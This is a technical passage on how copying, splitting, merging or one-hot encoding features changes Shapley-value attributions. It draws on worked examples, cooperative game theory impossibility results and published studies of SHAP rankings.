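With AND, A and B are complements because each contributes more when the other is already known. The first to join raises the expected output by only 0.09, and the second raises it by 0.9. Copies of B make it more likely that some version of B joins before A, so A more often makes the larger contribution. With OR, A and B are substitutes. Either one determines the prediction, so the first to join contributes 0.81 and the second contributes nothing. Copies of B make it more likely that some version of B joins first, so A more often contributes nothing.

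*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of the result for substitutes. A game is submodular if a player's marginal contribution never increases as the coalition grows. In such a game, the combined credit of a player's copies never falls when another copy is added, and it approaches the player's value on its own. The first copy brings the largest gain. In the paper's three-player example, one player contributes 3 to the empty coalition, 2 on average to a single other player and 1 to the other two together, so its Shapley value is (3 + 2 + 1)/3 = 2. When it plays as two identical players, the weights on these contributions change from ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ to ½, ⅓, ⅙, and the combined credit rises to 7/3. If marginal contributions never decrease as the coalition grows, the same proof with the inequalities reversed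 shows that copying can't raise the combined credit.

A game with many features can contain both kinds of interaction, so the copies' total credit can rise or fall. A feature whose marginal contributions don't depend on whether B is known keeps the same credit, so any change in that total comes from the features that do interact with B.

### Single rows and global scores

The AND model also shows why a change in one row may not carry over to the whole dataset. In the row (1, 1), copying B lowers the absolute value of its total credit from 0.495 to 0.36. In the row where A is 1 and B is 0, the absolute value falls from 0.055 to 0.04. In the other two rows it rises, from 0.045 to 0.06 where only B is 1 and from 0.005 to 0.0067 where both are 0. These changes cancel exactly when weighted by how common the rows are, so the mean absolute value of B's total credit stays at 0.018. A's global score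 also stays at 0.018. Each version of B now scores 0.009, so A ranks first globally, whereas A and B tied before the copy. The OR model behaves the same way, with 0.162 in place of 0.018.

This cancelling does not happen when an importance score comes from a single game for the whole dataset. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) defines the value of a set of features as its mutual information with the target, which is how many bits of uncertainty about the target the features remove. In the paper's example, the target is 1 when f₁ is true and at least one of f₂ and f₃ is true, and each feature is true half the time. The Shapley values are 0.65 for f₁ and 0.15 for each of the others. When three copies of f₁ are added, each of its four versions gets 0.15, while f₂ and f₃ get 0.18 each and rank highest.

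Most of the fall in f₁'s score comes from dividing its credit by four. The rest comes from the interaction, which shifts about 0.06 of the credit to f₂ and f₃ and leaves a total of about 0.59 for the four versions of f₁. Catav and colleagues point out that a scientist who suspects that one mechanism causes a disease may measure many proteins related to it, and the extra measurements will make each of those proteins look less important.

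### The interventional case depends on the model

Kumar and colleagues' derivation requires v({B}) = v({C}), which the interventional value function doesn't guarantee. If the model ignores C, then C is a null player and A and B keep the credit they had before. The same is true of path-dependent TreeSHAP, because a column that no tree splits on can't affect its estimates.

If the model does use C, the effect on A depends on how it uses C. Because C always equals B, the four models below give the same output as A AND B on every possible row of data. The credits are for the row in which every feature is 1.

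| Model | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A AND B | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0 |
| A × (B + C)/2 | 0.495 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |
| A AND (B OR C) | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| A AND B AND C | 0.36 | 0.315 | 0.315 |

The conditional credits are 0.63, 0.18 and 0.18 in all four models. In the last model, the interventional credits move in the opposite direction, with A losing credit and the two copies gaining it, to a combined 0.63. This happens because the output requires both B and C to be 1, but when B is known to be 1, the calculation still draws C from the background data, where it is usually 0. B and C therefore act as complements, but only in artificial rows where they disagree. A change in A's interventional credit after a copy is added doesn't by itself show whether A and B are complements or substitutes.

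### Changes in rank with real software

Real columns are rarely exact copies, and adding a column usually means training a new model. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, tested this case with simulated data on household electricity use. They added noisy near-copies of the dominant feature, base load, with correlations to it of about 0.98 or more. They then explained a random forest with TreeSHAP and measured the original column's share of all the credit and its share of the credit given to the original and its near-copies together. Dividing the first share by the second gives the approximate share of all the credit that the group receives.

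| Near-copies added | Original's share of all credit | Original's share of its family | Family's share of all credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.414 | 0.784 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.312 | 0.687 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.052 | 0.150 | 0.35 |

The original feature keeps more than an equal share of the family's credit. With one near-copy, it keeps 78%, compared with the 50% it would keep with an exact copy in the conditional game. With eight near-copies, it keeps 15%, much closer to an equal share of 11%. The noise in the near-copies may make the original slightly more useful to the trees, an advantage that matters less as the number of near-copies grows.

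The family's combined share also fell. Each set of columns needs its own forest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of retraining from the effect of dividing the credit. *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (2020) has the same problem. A neural network trained with two redundant and two irrelevant extra columns gave SHAP values that, even when summed, didn't match those of the original network.

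Sengupta and colleagues also compared the order of the original features before and after adding the near-copies. Their measure is 0 for an identical order, 1 for no association and 2 for a complete reversal. Adding one near-copy changed the TreeSHAP ranking enough to score 0.667. The score was the same with up to sixteen near-copies, then rose to 1.333 with thirty-two.

*AquaSense-ICS* (2026) uses a water-monitoring dataset that combines real and simulated sensor readings. Each source column has five altered copies, including one multiplied by a random factor and one with added noise. In an interventional TreeSHAP analysis, the temperature column scored 0.1046, its randomly rescaled copy 0.0867 and the column for total dissolved solids 0.0850, so a distorted duplicate of temperature ranked above a different physical measurement. On the real rows alone, the rescaled copy ranked first and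 the temperature column third. Summing each column's score with those of its copies gave a steadier ranking, with temperature still first and dissolved solids second.

The order of features can also change between models trained on the same columns. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on a breast cancer dataset and compared their SHAP rankings. "Worst perimeter" and "worst area", which have a correlation of 0.98, changed places in 48% of the comparisons, close to the 50% expected if their order were random. For "mean radius" and "mean perimeter", with a correlation of 0.99, the rate was 28%. Published studies had treated rankings of these features as stable.

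A near-copy can raise another feature's score rather than lower it. *Accurate predictive model of band gap with selected important features* (2025) describes a model of materials with 18 features, two of which, σ(Z) and σ(m), are nearly redundant. (These symbols usually stand for the spread in atomic number and in atomic mass among a compound's elements.) σ(m) ranked third, with a score of 0.67, but fell to fifteenth, with a score of 0.03, when σ(Z) was removed. Dilution would have had the opposite effect, since removing one of two features that share credit should raise the other's score. The paper describes a counterbalancing effect in which the two features inflate each other's scores, as with the large weights of 5 and −4 in the earlier linear example. An analyst who sees a high score for one of two near-copies therefore can't assume that the score understates the importance of the shared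 quantity.

### Selecting features by a cut-off

Analysts often use SHAP rankings to shorten a list of features, keeping either the top few or all those above a threshold. Copies can distort this selection in two ways.

The more damaging error is to remove every version of a quantity. In the additive example, B is worth 6 and A is worth 4. With four versions of B, each receives 1.5, so a threshold of 2 removes all four and keeps A, although B was the more important input. In the AND model, five versions of B receive 0.045 each, so a threshold of 0.05 removes them all, and without any version of B the expected output for the row (1, 1) is only 0.1. In the OR model, A loses credit along with the copies. With twenty versions of B, every column, including A, receives about 0.039 and falls below the same threshold. Miroshnikov and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which highly dependent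 features that carry information about the target fall to the bottom of the ranking while less useful independent features rise.

Checking for correlated features after ranking them by SHAP score may come too late. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* checks for correlations only among the 25 features with the highest SHAP scores. This can remove duplicates from that list, but it can't restore a quantity whose copies all ranked below 25th.

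Removing one column at a time is safer, provided that the analyst recalculates the credits after each removal. In the additive example, dropping one of the four versions of B raises each of the other three from 1.5 to 2, so none is below the threshold and the procedure stops with B still in the data. Each step requires a new set of Shapley values and often a new model. Entering all the versions as a single player avoids splitting B's credit.

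The opposite error is to keep a feature that adds nothing. *MinShap* (2026) gives an example with three features in a chain. X₁ has variance 1, X₂ is X₁ plus noise, X₃ is X₂ plus noise, and the target is X₃ plus noise, with each noise term also having variance 1. The value of a set of features is the variance of the target that it explains. Once X₃ is known, the other two features explain no additional variance. But X₂ still contributes whenever it is added before X₃, and the Shapley values of X₁, X₂ and X₃ are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83.

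Suppose the target also depends on an independent feature Z, which explains another 0.7 units of variance. Z gets a credit of 0.7, so the two features with the most credit are X₃ and X₂. Together they explain 3 units of variance, whereas X₃ and Z would explain 3.7. A Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all coalitions, while feature selection depends on what the feature adds to the features already chosen.

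### Two audits of one function

Kumar and colleagues consider a case where B is a sensitive feature, such as a protected attribute, and C is a non-sensitive feature that matches it perfectly. One auditor lists A and B as the players, and another lists A, B and C. Both analyze the same function and calculate correctly, but they report different numbers. In the additive example, the first auditor finds that B has the most credit, with 6 to A's 4. The second finds that B has only 3 and ranks below A.

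Under the conditional value function, C does not have to be an input to the model. A company that wanted a sensitive feature to look unimportant could therefore add more proxies for it to the explanation without changing the model. The second auditor could respond by adding the credits of B and C. This gives the correct total of 6 in the additive example, but the interaction still distorts the total in the other two. The sum is 0.36 instead of 0.495 for AND, and 0.54 instead of 0.405 for OR.

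## Copying, splitting and merging players

The two auditors disagree because they list different players. Economists and political scientists faced this problem long before anyone used Shapley values to explain machine-learning models. When a party splits in two before an election, or two unions negotiate as one, the Shapley values of everyone involved depend on who counts as a player.

### Three operations

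Suppose two players, i₁ and i₂, take the place of player i, and together they are worth exactly what i was worth:

v′(S ∪ {i₁, i₂}) = v(S ∪ {i}) for every coalition S of other players

They are copies if either one is enough. In the definition that Han and colleagues give, v′(S ∪ {i₁}) and v′(S ∪ {i₂}) then also equal v(S ∪ {i}). In a split, each part carries only some of what i carried, as when a street column and a town column replace a full address. Merging goes the other way. Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, turn a set T of players into one player, with

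vᵀ(S ∪ {T}) = v(S ∪ T)

Merging the copies or the parts of i restores the original game. v determines the result of every merger, but a split also requires values that v doesn't specify, for the coalitions that contain one part without the other. These values determine whether the player gains or loses by splitting.

### Agreements between two players

Haller (1994), in *Collusion Properties of Values*, studied two kinds of agreement between players. Béal, Rémila and Solal (2014) note in *Decomposition of the space of TU-games* that these agreements keep the same set of players, whereas a merger reduces it. In one kind, the proxy agreement, one player acts for both and the other becomes a null player, contributing nothing. A null player doesn't affect anyone else's Shapley value, so the pair's total is the same as after a merger.

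In an association agreement, any member can bring in all the others. *Inclusive Collusion Neutrality on Networks* (Cho and Ju, 2016) defines the new value of a coalition S as v(S ∪ I) if S contains any member of the association I, and as v(S) otherwise. This amounts to merging the members and then giving each a copy of the merged player. The paper also describes the opposite arrangement, in which the members contribute nothing until all are present.

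Copying, splitting or merging players can change their total Shapley value. Suppose five voters have one vote each and the quota is four, so v(S) is 1 if S has at least four votes and 0 otherwise. A voter's Shapley value is the share of arrival orders in which that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Each voter gets 1/5, so any two get 0.4 in total. If two voters merge into one player with two votes, that player is decisive when at least two of the other three voters have already arrived. This happens in half the orders, so the pair's total rises to 0.5.

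| How the pair's votes join | Pair's total |
| --- | --- |
| Separately | 0.4 |
| With a single player who holds both (proxy) | 0.5 |
| When the earlier of the two arrives (association) | 0.3 |
| When the later of the two arrives | 0.7 |

The single player arrives third or fourth out of four in half of the orders, and so has at least two outsiders ahead of it. With two separate players, there are five positions, and the two can occupy any of ten equally likely pairs of them. The earlier player has at least two outsiders ahead of it in three of those pairs, and the later player does in seven.

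Haller found that an association weakens two players when every player has one vote and the quota is high enough. With five voters, an association weakens the pair at quotas of four and five but raises the pair's total to 0.5 at a quota of three. Proxy agreements can also weaken a pair in some games with unequal votes.

Under the conditional value function, duplicated columns behave like players in an association agreement. Listing them as one player corresponds to the proxy agreement.

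### Splitting a vote

In *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2011) study how much power a player can gain by splitting its votes between two identities. In their examples, three players start with two votes each, and each player's power, measured by its Shapley value, is 1/3. One of them then splits into two players with one vote each.

With a quota of six, winning requires every vote, so the four players after the split are interchangeable and get 1/4 each. The two halves together now have 1/2. With a quota of five, a half is decisive only if it arrives third and the other half arrives last. That happens in 2 of the 24 orders for each half, so the halves get 1/12 each and 1/6 together. With a quota of four, a half is decisive if it arrives third and one of the two-vote players arrives last. That happens in 4 of the 24 orders, so the halves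 get 1/6 each and their total stays at 1/3.

The last column below shows the result of copying the player instead, so that either version alone brings two votes but both together still bring only two.

| Quota | Whole player | Two halves | Two copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

At a quota of six, winning requires every player, so arriving late is an advantage. Splitting a player therefore helps it, because the halves are useful only together and their votes count when the later half arrives. Copying hurts it, because the votes count when the earlier copy arrives. At a quota of five, the other two players have four votes and need only one more. Either half can supply it, so the halves act as copies even though each has only half of the original player's votes.

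Aziz and colleagues prove that, in a voting game that starts with n players, splitting a player in two multiplies its power by at least 2/(n + 1) and at most 2n/(n + 1), which is always less than 2. Both bounds come from counting orders. For each order in which the original player is decisive, the two parts can stand side by side in its place, and one of them will be decisive whichever comes first, so the split produces at least two such orders. It produces at most 2n, because at least one part must stay in that place while the other can go into any of the n gaps around the remaining players. The split also multiplies the total number of orders by n + 1.

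With three players, the factors are 3/2 and 1/2. The examples with quotas of six and five reach these factors exactly. With 20 players, the lower factor is 2/21, so a player can lose more than nine tenths of its power by splitting.

These bounds depend on extra votes never turning a win into a loss. Predictions lack this property, because a feature can raise the expected output in one coalition and lower it in another. Suppose B contributes 1 when it joins before A and −1 when it joins after. B's credit is 0, but adding an exact copy of B gives the two a total credit of 1/3 under the conditional function, so the ratio cannot be bounded.

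### The joint-bargaining paradox

If three partners earn 1 only when all of them agree, each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If two of them appoint a single negotiator, the game has only two players, each with a value of 1/2, so the pair's total falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

The economist John Harsanyi discussed this paradox in 1977 for the Nash bargaining solution, which chooses the division with the largest product of the parties' gains. Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* gives an example in which three people divide one unit of money. One values money in proportion to the amount, and the other two in proportion to its square root. The Nash solution gives them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If one person represents the two with square-root preferences, the pair's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

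Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, reports other economists' explanation that each separate player has a "right to talk", while a merged pair has one such right instead of two. Imai points out that the loss arises because the pair must act as one player. In an earlier model by Imai and Watanabe, coalition members shared their earnings but could still act individually. Forming a coalition changed nothing in that model when everyone valued money in proportion to the amount.

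Merging can benefit the players who merge, depending on the game. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, find that it never does in pure bargaining, where nothing happens without everyone's consent, but that it can elsewhere. Knudsen and Østerdal give an example for the Shapley value with four interchangeable players, whose coalitions of one, two, three and four members are worth 1, 3, 6 and 9. Each player gets 9/4. If two merge, they get 14/3 together, slightly more than their combined 9/2 before merging.

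Changing one coalition's value can reverse the effect of merging. In a three-person economy that Vidal-Puga discusses, two traders are worth 2.5 together without the third, and merging raises their combined Shapley value from 2.44 to 2.50. If they are worth only 2 together and every other coalition's value stays the same, merging lowers their combined Shapley value from 2.27 to 2.25.

### Why a different formula does not help

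Any rule that satisfies symmetry and efficiency, including the Shapley value, can reward copying. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) shows this with an example in which the players are features for sale. Two sellers offer identical features, either of which is enough for the buyer's prediction. By symmetry and efficiency, each seller receives 1/2 of the total. If one seller lists her feature twice, the market has three interchangeable players with 1/3 each, so she receives 2/3, although the prediction is no better.

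To keep her total at 1/2, a rule would have to give 1/4 to each of her listings and 1/2 to her rival's, which breaks symmetry. The argument therefore applies to every symmetric and efficient rule, without requiring additivity or the null-player axiom. It also covers features that aren't identical, as long as each determines the prediction on its own, as A and B do in the OR model.

Copying a player can also reduce its owner's total. *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value* (Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) gives an example in which skills a and b together earn 1, and each receives 1/2. If the owner of b also declares skill c, which can do the same job as b, then a receives 2/3 and b and c receive 1/6 each. The owner's total falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so the owner does better by hiding c.

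Knudsen and Østerdal prove a more general result about merging. They call a rule merging-proof if players never gain by merging, and splitting-proof if a player never gains by splitting. A rule with both properties must give a merged player exactly what its members received separately. Their Proposition 1 states that no anonymous rule has both properties, where a rule is anonymous if relabelling the players merely relabels their credits. The proof compares three games:

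| Game | Values of the coalitions |
| --- | --- |
| v, with players 1, 2 and 3 | Players 1 and 2 are worth 1 each alone and player 3 is worth 2; {1,2} is worth 4; {1,3} and {2,3} are worth 3; all three are worth 6 |
| w, with three interchangeable players | 2 for one player, 4 for two, 6 for three |
| q, with four interchangeable players | 1 for one player, 2 for two, 3 for three, 6 for four |

Suppose that some anonymous rule has both properties.

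1. In w, each player receives 2. Merging two of them produces a player worth 4 alone and a player worth 2 alone, who are worth 6 together. The merged player must receive 4.
2. Merging players 1 and 2 in v produces the same two-player game, so those two must receive 4 between them in v. They are interchangeable, so each receives 2, which leaves 2 for player 3.
3. In q, each player receives 6/4 = 1.5. Merging three of them produces a player worth 3 alone and a player worth 1 alone, who are worth 6 together. The merged player must receive 4.5.
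4. Merging players 2 and 3 in v also produces this game, so they must receive 4.5 between them in v. But by step 2 they receive 4.

The Shapley value is not splitting-proof in game q, where three players receive a total of 4.5 separately but only 4 after merging. Other rules fail to be merging-proof or splitting-proof in other games. A rule can have one of these properties without the other. For example, dividing v(N) equally among the players is merging-proof but gives every player an incentive to split.

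The proof uses anonymity and efficiency, which Knudsen and Østerdal build into their definition of a solution. No step adds two games together, so giving up additivity would not help. Giving up efficiency can help. The Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally, gives a merged pair the same total credit as the two players received separately, but its credits need not add up to v(N).

Even without symmetry, no rule can combine efficiency, the null-player axiom and neutrality to collusion, as van den Brink (2012) proves in *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks*. Cho and Ju prove a version for associations. Their three-player argument uses three games. The first pays 1 only if players 1 and 3 are present, the second only if players 2 and 3 are present, and the third only if all three are present. If players 1 and 2 form an association, all three become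 the same game, which pays 1 when player 3 is present with player 1 or player 2.

If the association doesn't change the partners' total, that total must have been the same in all three games, and so must player 3's credit. By the same reasoning, players 1 and 2 each have a fixed credit in every such game that requires them. In the games that require only two players, the null-player axiom gives the third player nothing, so any two of the fixed credits add up to 1. Each credit is therefore 1/2. But in the game that requires all three players, the credits add up to 3/2 instead of the 1 that efficiency requires. Cho and Ju show that the conflict disappears if players can associate only along the links of a tree-shaped network and each player's credit depends on their place in the tree.

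All these proofs also assume that the rule depends only on the game and not on how its players came about. Vidal-Puga (2012), the published version of the "right to talk" paper, drops this assumption by weighting each merged player by its number of members. When three players of q merge, the merged player has weight 3 and the other player has weight 1. The merged player gets its own 3 plus three quarters of the joint 2, or 4.5, which is what its members had before. But when players 2 and 3 merge in v, they receive 3 plus two thirds of 2, or about 4.33, instead of 4. The weights remove Harsanyi's paradox for convex games, in which players never contribute less to a larger coalition, but they don't make merging neutral.

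The "Attribution Impossibility" described by Caraker and colleagues is a separate result about how retraining a model changes the rankings of correlated features. Here, the model and its outputs stay fixed.

### Do the results apply to features?

Merging-proofness concerns incentives, which the columns of a dataset don't have. Han and colleagues describe features as "passive entities", which don't choose to join the game. In most explanations, an analyst chooses the players, and no player gains from a higher score. Data markets are an exception, since sellers decide how often to list the same data.

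The arithmetic does not depend on incentives, though, and any set of values v(S), including those in these proofs, can come from a model. If a model has n independent yes-or-no features and the row being explained has every feature equal to 1, then v(N) fixes the model's output for that row. The value of each coalition that lacks one feature then fixes the output for the row in which only that feature is 0, and continuing down to the empty coalition fixes the remaining outputs. Merging features means treating them as known or unknown together, which matches the definition of vᵀ exactly.

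One can take this as an objection to attribution itself. Someone who asks how much income mattered in a loan decision does not expect the answer to depend on how a table divides the data into columns. The proofs show that no symmetric and efficient rule based on v alone can meet that expectation for every model.

Defenders of Shapley values can answer that any division is among particular parties. If a couple and a friend share a flat, the couple owes half of the rent when they divide it by household and two thirds when they divide it by person, and both calculations are correct. Knudsen and Østerdal present the choice of players partly as a matter of modelling, since players may stand for unions, nations or factors of production and may be defined in several ways. On this view, both auditors were correct because they were answering different questions.

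Different lists do define different games, as the defenders say, but the flatmates can at least argue about whether household or person is the fairer basis. A feature list often comes from a database that someone designed for another purpose, in which case nobody has chosen what the scores measure. The choice of list matters less when the features in question don't interact with the rest, as in the additive example. When they do, as in the AND model, B's total means little without the list that produced it.

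Ohta and colleagues avoid the problem in their setting by assigning credit to a fixed list of skills. Each agent is paid the sum for its skills, so the total stays the same if one agent uses several names or several agents pose as one. This requires an organizer who knows every possible skill, and no two identities may claim the same one. Different skills that do the same job still count separately, as b and c did in their example. Anyone who applied this method to a patient dataset would first have to decide whether height in centimetres and height in inches are one skill or two.

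## Categorical features and one-hot columns

For categorical features, data preparation usually determines the number of players. A feature such as occupation has no numerical scale, so analysts often use one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own 0/1 column. Dummy encoding does the same but drops the column for one category, the reference, whose members have a 0 in every remaining column. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) uses the Adult dataset, a set of US census records for predicting income. Its 12 features become 106 columns after one-hot encoding, and occupation alone would receive 15 scores. The original data also record education twice, in words and as a number, and Patel drops the numerical copy before training.

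### Recodings that change nothing

*Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2022) proves that applying an invertible function to each feature separately doesn't change any conditional Shapley value, as long as the model is adjusted to undo the change. For example, a model that takes height in inches and converts it to centimetres has the same conditional Shapley values as one that takes centimetres directly.

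Their proof deals with smooth transformations of continuous features, but the argument requires only a one-to-one match between old and new values, so it also covers numbering a feature's categories in any order. Interventional Shapley values don't change either, because fixing height at 180 cm produces the same predictions as fixing it at 70.9 inches.

This result applies to a single function, and retraining a model on recoded data usually produces a different one. Kopp, Maudet and colleagues found in *Encoding Matters* that the encoding of a categorical variable affected how much a small neural network relied on it. Even for a single function, the result can fail if the background data are averages instead of real rows, because the average of the logarithms of some incomes isn't the logarithm of their average.

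One-hot encoding is also invertible, since the category and its columns determine each other. But it turns one feature into several, and Amoukou and colleagues point out that this changes the number of players and so can change the Shapley values of every feature in the model.

### One model, many sets of column scores

Suppose an additive model of insurance premiums adds 0 for customers in villages, 1 for those in towns and 3 for those in cities. Half the customers live in villages, 30% in towns and 20% in cities, so the average contribution is 0.9. For a customer in a city, the home feature should receive 3 − 0.9 = 2.1.

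In an additive model, a column's interventional credit is its weight times the result of its value minus its average. For the city customer, the village column gets 0, the town column gets 1 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.3, and the city column gets 3 × (1 − 0.2) = 2.4.

If we rewrite the model with the city as the reference, the weights become −3, −2 and 0, and the constant term rises by 3, so every customer pays the same premium as before. The village column now gets −3 × (0 − 0.5) = 1.5, the town column gets −2 × (0 − 0.3) = 0.6, and the city column gets 0.

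| Weights for village, town and city | Village | Town | City | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 3 (village as reference) | 0 | −0.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| −1, 0, 2 (town as reference) | 0.5 | 0 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| −3, −2, 0 (city as reference) | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 2.1 |
| −1.33, −0.33, 1.67 (weights adding to 0) | 0.67 | 0.10 | 1.33 | 2.1 |

A weak ridge penalty on all three columns leads to the last row, because it prefers the smallest squared weights.

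Each column's credit depends on an arbitrary choice of weights and constant term, but the sum of the credits doesn't. The three columns always add up to 1, so adding a constant c to every weight and subtracting it from the constant term doesn't change any prediction. Each column's credit changes by c times the difference between the column's value and its average. These differences add up to zero because the columns total 1 both for this customer and on average. As with a·x₁ + b·x₂ for a column and its copy, the models agree on all real rows but have different interventional credits.

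The conditional credits are 0.66, 0.19 and 1.26 for all four sets of weights, since they depend only on predictions for real customers. But they change if dummy encoding removes the reference column from the list of players. Without the village column, the town column gets −0.02 and the city column 2.12. Without the city column, the village column gets 1.52 and the town column 0.58.

The village column gets some credit even when the customer lives in a city. Amoukou and colleagues show that a column's conditional credit is an average of comparisons between groups of categories. Learning that the customer doesn't live in a village leaves only towns and cities, which raises the expected contribution of home from 0.9 to 1.8. The village column receives credit for that increase when it joins first.

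An analyst can compare categories using the feature's total credit. In this model, the total is −0.9 for customers in villages, 0.1 for those in towns and 2.1 for those in cities, regardless of which category is the reference. The differences between these totals match the model's original effects of 1 for a town and 3 for a city, relative to a village.

### Adding absolute values

The scores must be added with their signs. With the village as reference, the absolute values of the city customer's scores add up to 0 + 0.3 + 2.4 = 2.7 instead of 2.1. With the city as reference, the absolute values do add up to 2.1, but only because none of the scores is negative.

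Global scores have the same problem, because they average absolute values. If one first adds each customer's signed scores and then averages the absolute totals, home gets 0.90 under every choice of reference. If one instead computes a global score for each column and adds those, the result depends on the reference:

| Reference | Mean absolute value of the summed credit | Sum of the columns' global scores |
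| --- | --- | --- |
| Village | 0.90 | 1.38 |
| Town | 0.90 | 1.14 |
| City | 0.90 | 2.34 |

The second method never gives a smaller score than the first, so it tends to rank categorical features higher relative to numerical ones.

Leaving the columns separate can have the opposite effect. Suppose a feature has ten equally common categories, five that raise the prediction by 1 and five that lower it by 1. The feature's global score is 1, but each column's is 0.18, because each column is 0 for 90% of people. A numerical feature with a score of 0.5 would rank above all ten columns, although it matters half as much as the feature they encode. Adding the ten columns' global scores would give 1.8, which is too high.

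*Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026) uses the first method. It adds the signed scores of all the columns from one clinical variable for each patient, then takes the mean absolute value across patients. This avoids the false increase, but the tree model may still contain interactions that make the signed sum inaccurate.

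### Smokers and non-smokers

When a feature has only two categories, its one-hot columns are exact copies in the sense used earlier, since each determines the other. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical model with the columns smoker=yes and smoker=no. An explanation may give both columns high importance, so that a patient's low risk of lung cancer seems to have two separate reasons, being a non-smoker and not being a smoker. It may also give one column high importance and the other little.

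Suppose smoking adds 10 points to the predicted risk and 20% of patients smoke. In an additive model, a non-smoker's smoking status should receive a credit of −2. Under the conditional value function, the smoker=yes and smoker=no columns always receive −1 each. Under the interventional function, they receive −2 and 0 if the model puts a weight of 10 on smoker=yes, and 0 and −2 if it puts −10 on smoker=no. Weights of 15 and 5 give the same predictions with a different constant term, but the credits are then −3 and 1, so the patient's smoker=no column would appear to raise the risk.

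The signed sum is −2 in each case. But if smoking interacts with another feature, the sum can also be wrong, for the same reason that a copy changed B's total credit in the AND and OR models. Dropping one of the two columns solves the problem, because the remaining column carries the whole feature as a single player. With three or more categories, dropping one column still leaves several players.

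### When the sum is wrong

The argument of Amoukou and colleagues starts from efficiency. Let X be a numerical feature and Z a categorical one. The prediction and the average prediction are the same before and after encoding, so

credit of X + credit of Z = new credit of X + sum of the credits of Z's columns

Despite this equation, the sum of the columns' credits can differ from Z's original credit, because adding players changes the weights on the marginal contributions and creates coalitions in which some of Z's columns are known and others aren't. If the sum is too high, X's credit is too low by the same amount. Summing the columns' credits can't correct this, because it leaves X's credit unchanged.

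They also prove that treating all the columns of Z as one player removes both errors under the conditional function. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, prove the same for the interventional function, and call adding up the columns' Shapley values "a common misconception". A single player's columns are always known or unknown together, so their values all come from the same row and every coalition has the value it had before encoding.

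The sum is still correct in the additive premium model, but it can be wrong when features interact. Suppose a second model adds a charge of 100 for customers who live in a city and drive for work. Half of the customers drive for work, regardless of where they live. The average added charge is therefore 10. A customer who lives in a village and drives for work doesn't pay it, which leaves −10 to divide among the features.

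A decision tree can represent this rule by checking either whether the city column is 1 or whether the village and town columns are both 0. Both trees give the correct charge for every real customer.

| Players and model | Driving for work | Home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Home as one feature, either value function | 5 | −15 |
| Separate columns, interventional, tree with city | 5 | −15 |
| Separate columns, interventional, tree with village and town | 7.5 | −17.5 |
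| Separate columns, conditional, either tree | 3.7 | −13.7 |

The last three values for home are sums over its columns. In the third row, the village column gets −27.5 and the town column gets 10, although the customer doesn't live in a town.

The error in that row comes from how interactions are divided. The interventional game contains a joint piece of −15 for village, town and driving. With separate columns, each of the three gets −5, so home gets −10 in total. With home as one player, home and driving get −7.5 each. The difference of 2.5 is the error in the table. In general, adding up the columns' Shapley values is guaranteed to give the right result only if no joint piece includes two or more columns of the categorical feature and another feature.

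Dummy encoding can make this problem unavoidable. If city is the reference category, it has no column, so a tree has to use the village and town columns to identify customers who live in cities.

### How large the error is in practice

Amoukou and colleagues simulated a model with one categorical and three continuous features. The categorical feature has three equally common categories, a, b and c, and the category determines the weights on the continuous features:

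| Category | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| b | −5 | −10 | −8 |
| c | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The continuous features average 0 in every category, so the average prediction is also 0. For a row in category a with the values 0.35, −1.61 and −0.11, the prediction is −5.03. The Shapley values sum to −5.03 under every encoding, but the summed credit of the categorical feature was positive under one encoding and negative under another, and its sign was often wrong. The credits of the continuous features also changed considerably.

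They then explained 1,000 new rows and compared the credits with those of the original four features. The errors were large for almost all rows, and dummy encoding did much worse than one-hot encoding in this example.

The sum can be very inaccurate in the simulation, though this is a hard case. Every weight changes sign between categories a and b, so most of the category's effect is an interaction. The error measure also divides each feature's error by its true credit, which makes small errors look large when the true credit is close to zero.

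A test on real data found a smaller effect. Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021), in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, trained a random forest on four categorical features of the Adult dataset: marital status, type of employer, race and education. They explained the model's predictions for 5,000 people twice, once by adding up the credits of each feature's columns and once by treating those columns as a single player. The order of the features differed for 10% of the people. In the example they plotted, education was important under the first method but not the second. They calculated these credits with path-dependent TreeSHAP, which their 2022 paper found inaccurate when features are dependent, so the 10% compares two estimates and is not an error rate against the true values.

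### Rows with two categories or none

The interventional function combines the known values of one person with background values from another. When the one-hot columns of a feature are separate players, the combined input can have two categories at once, or none.

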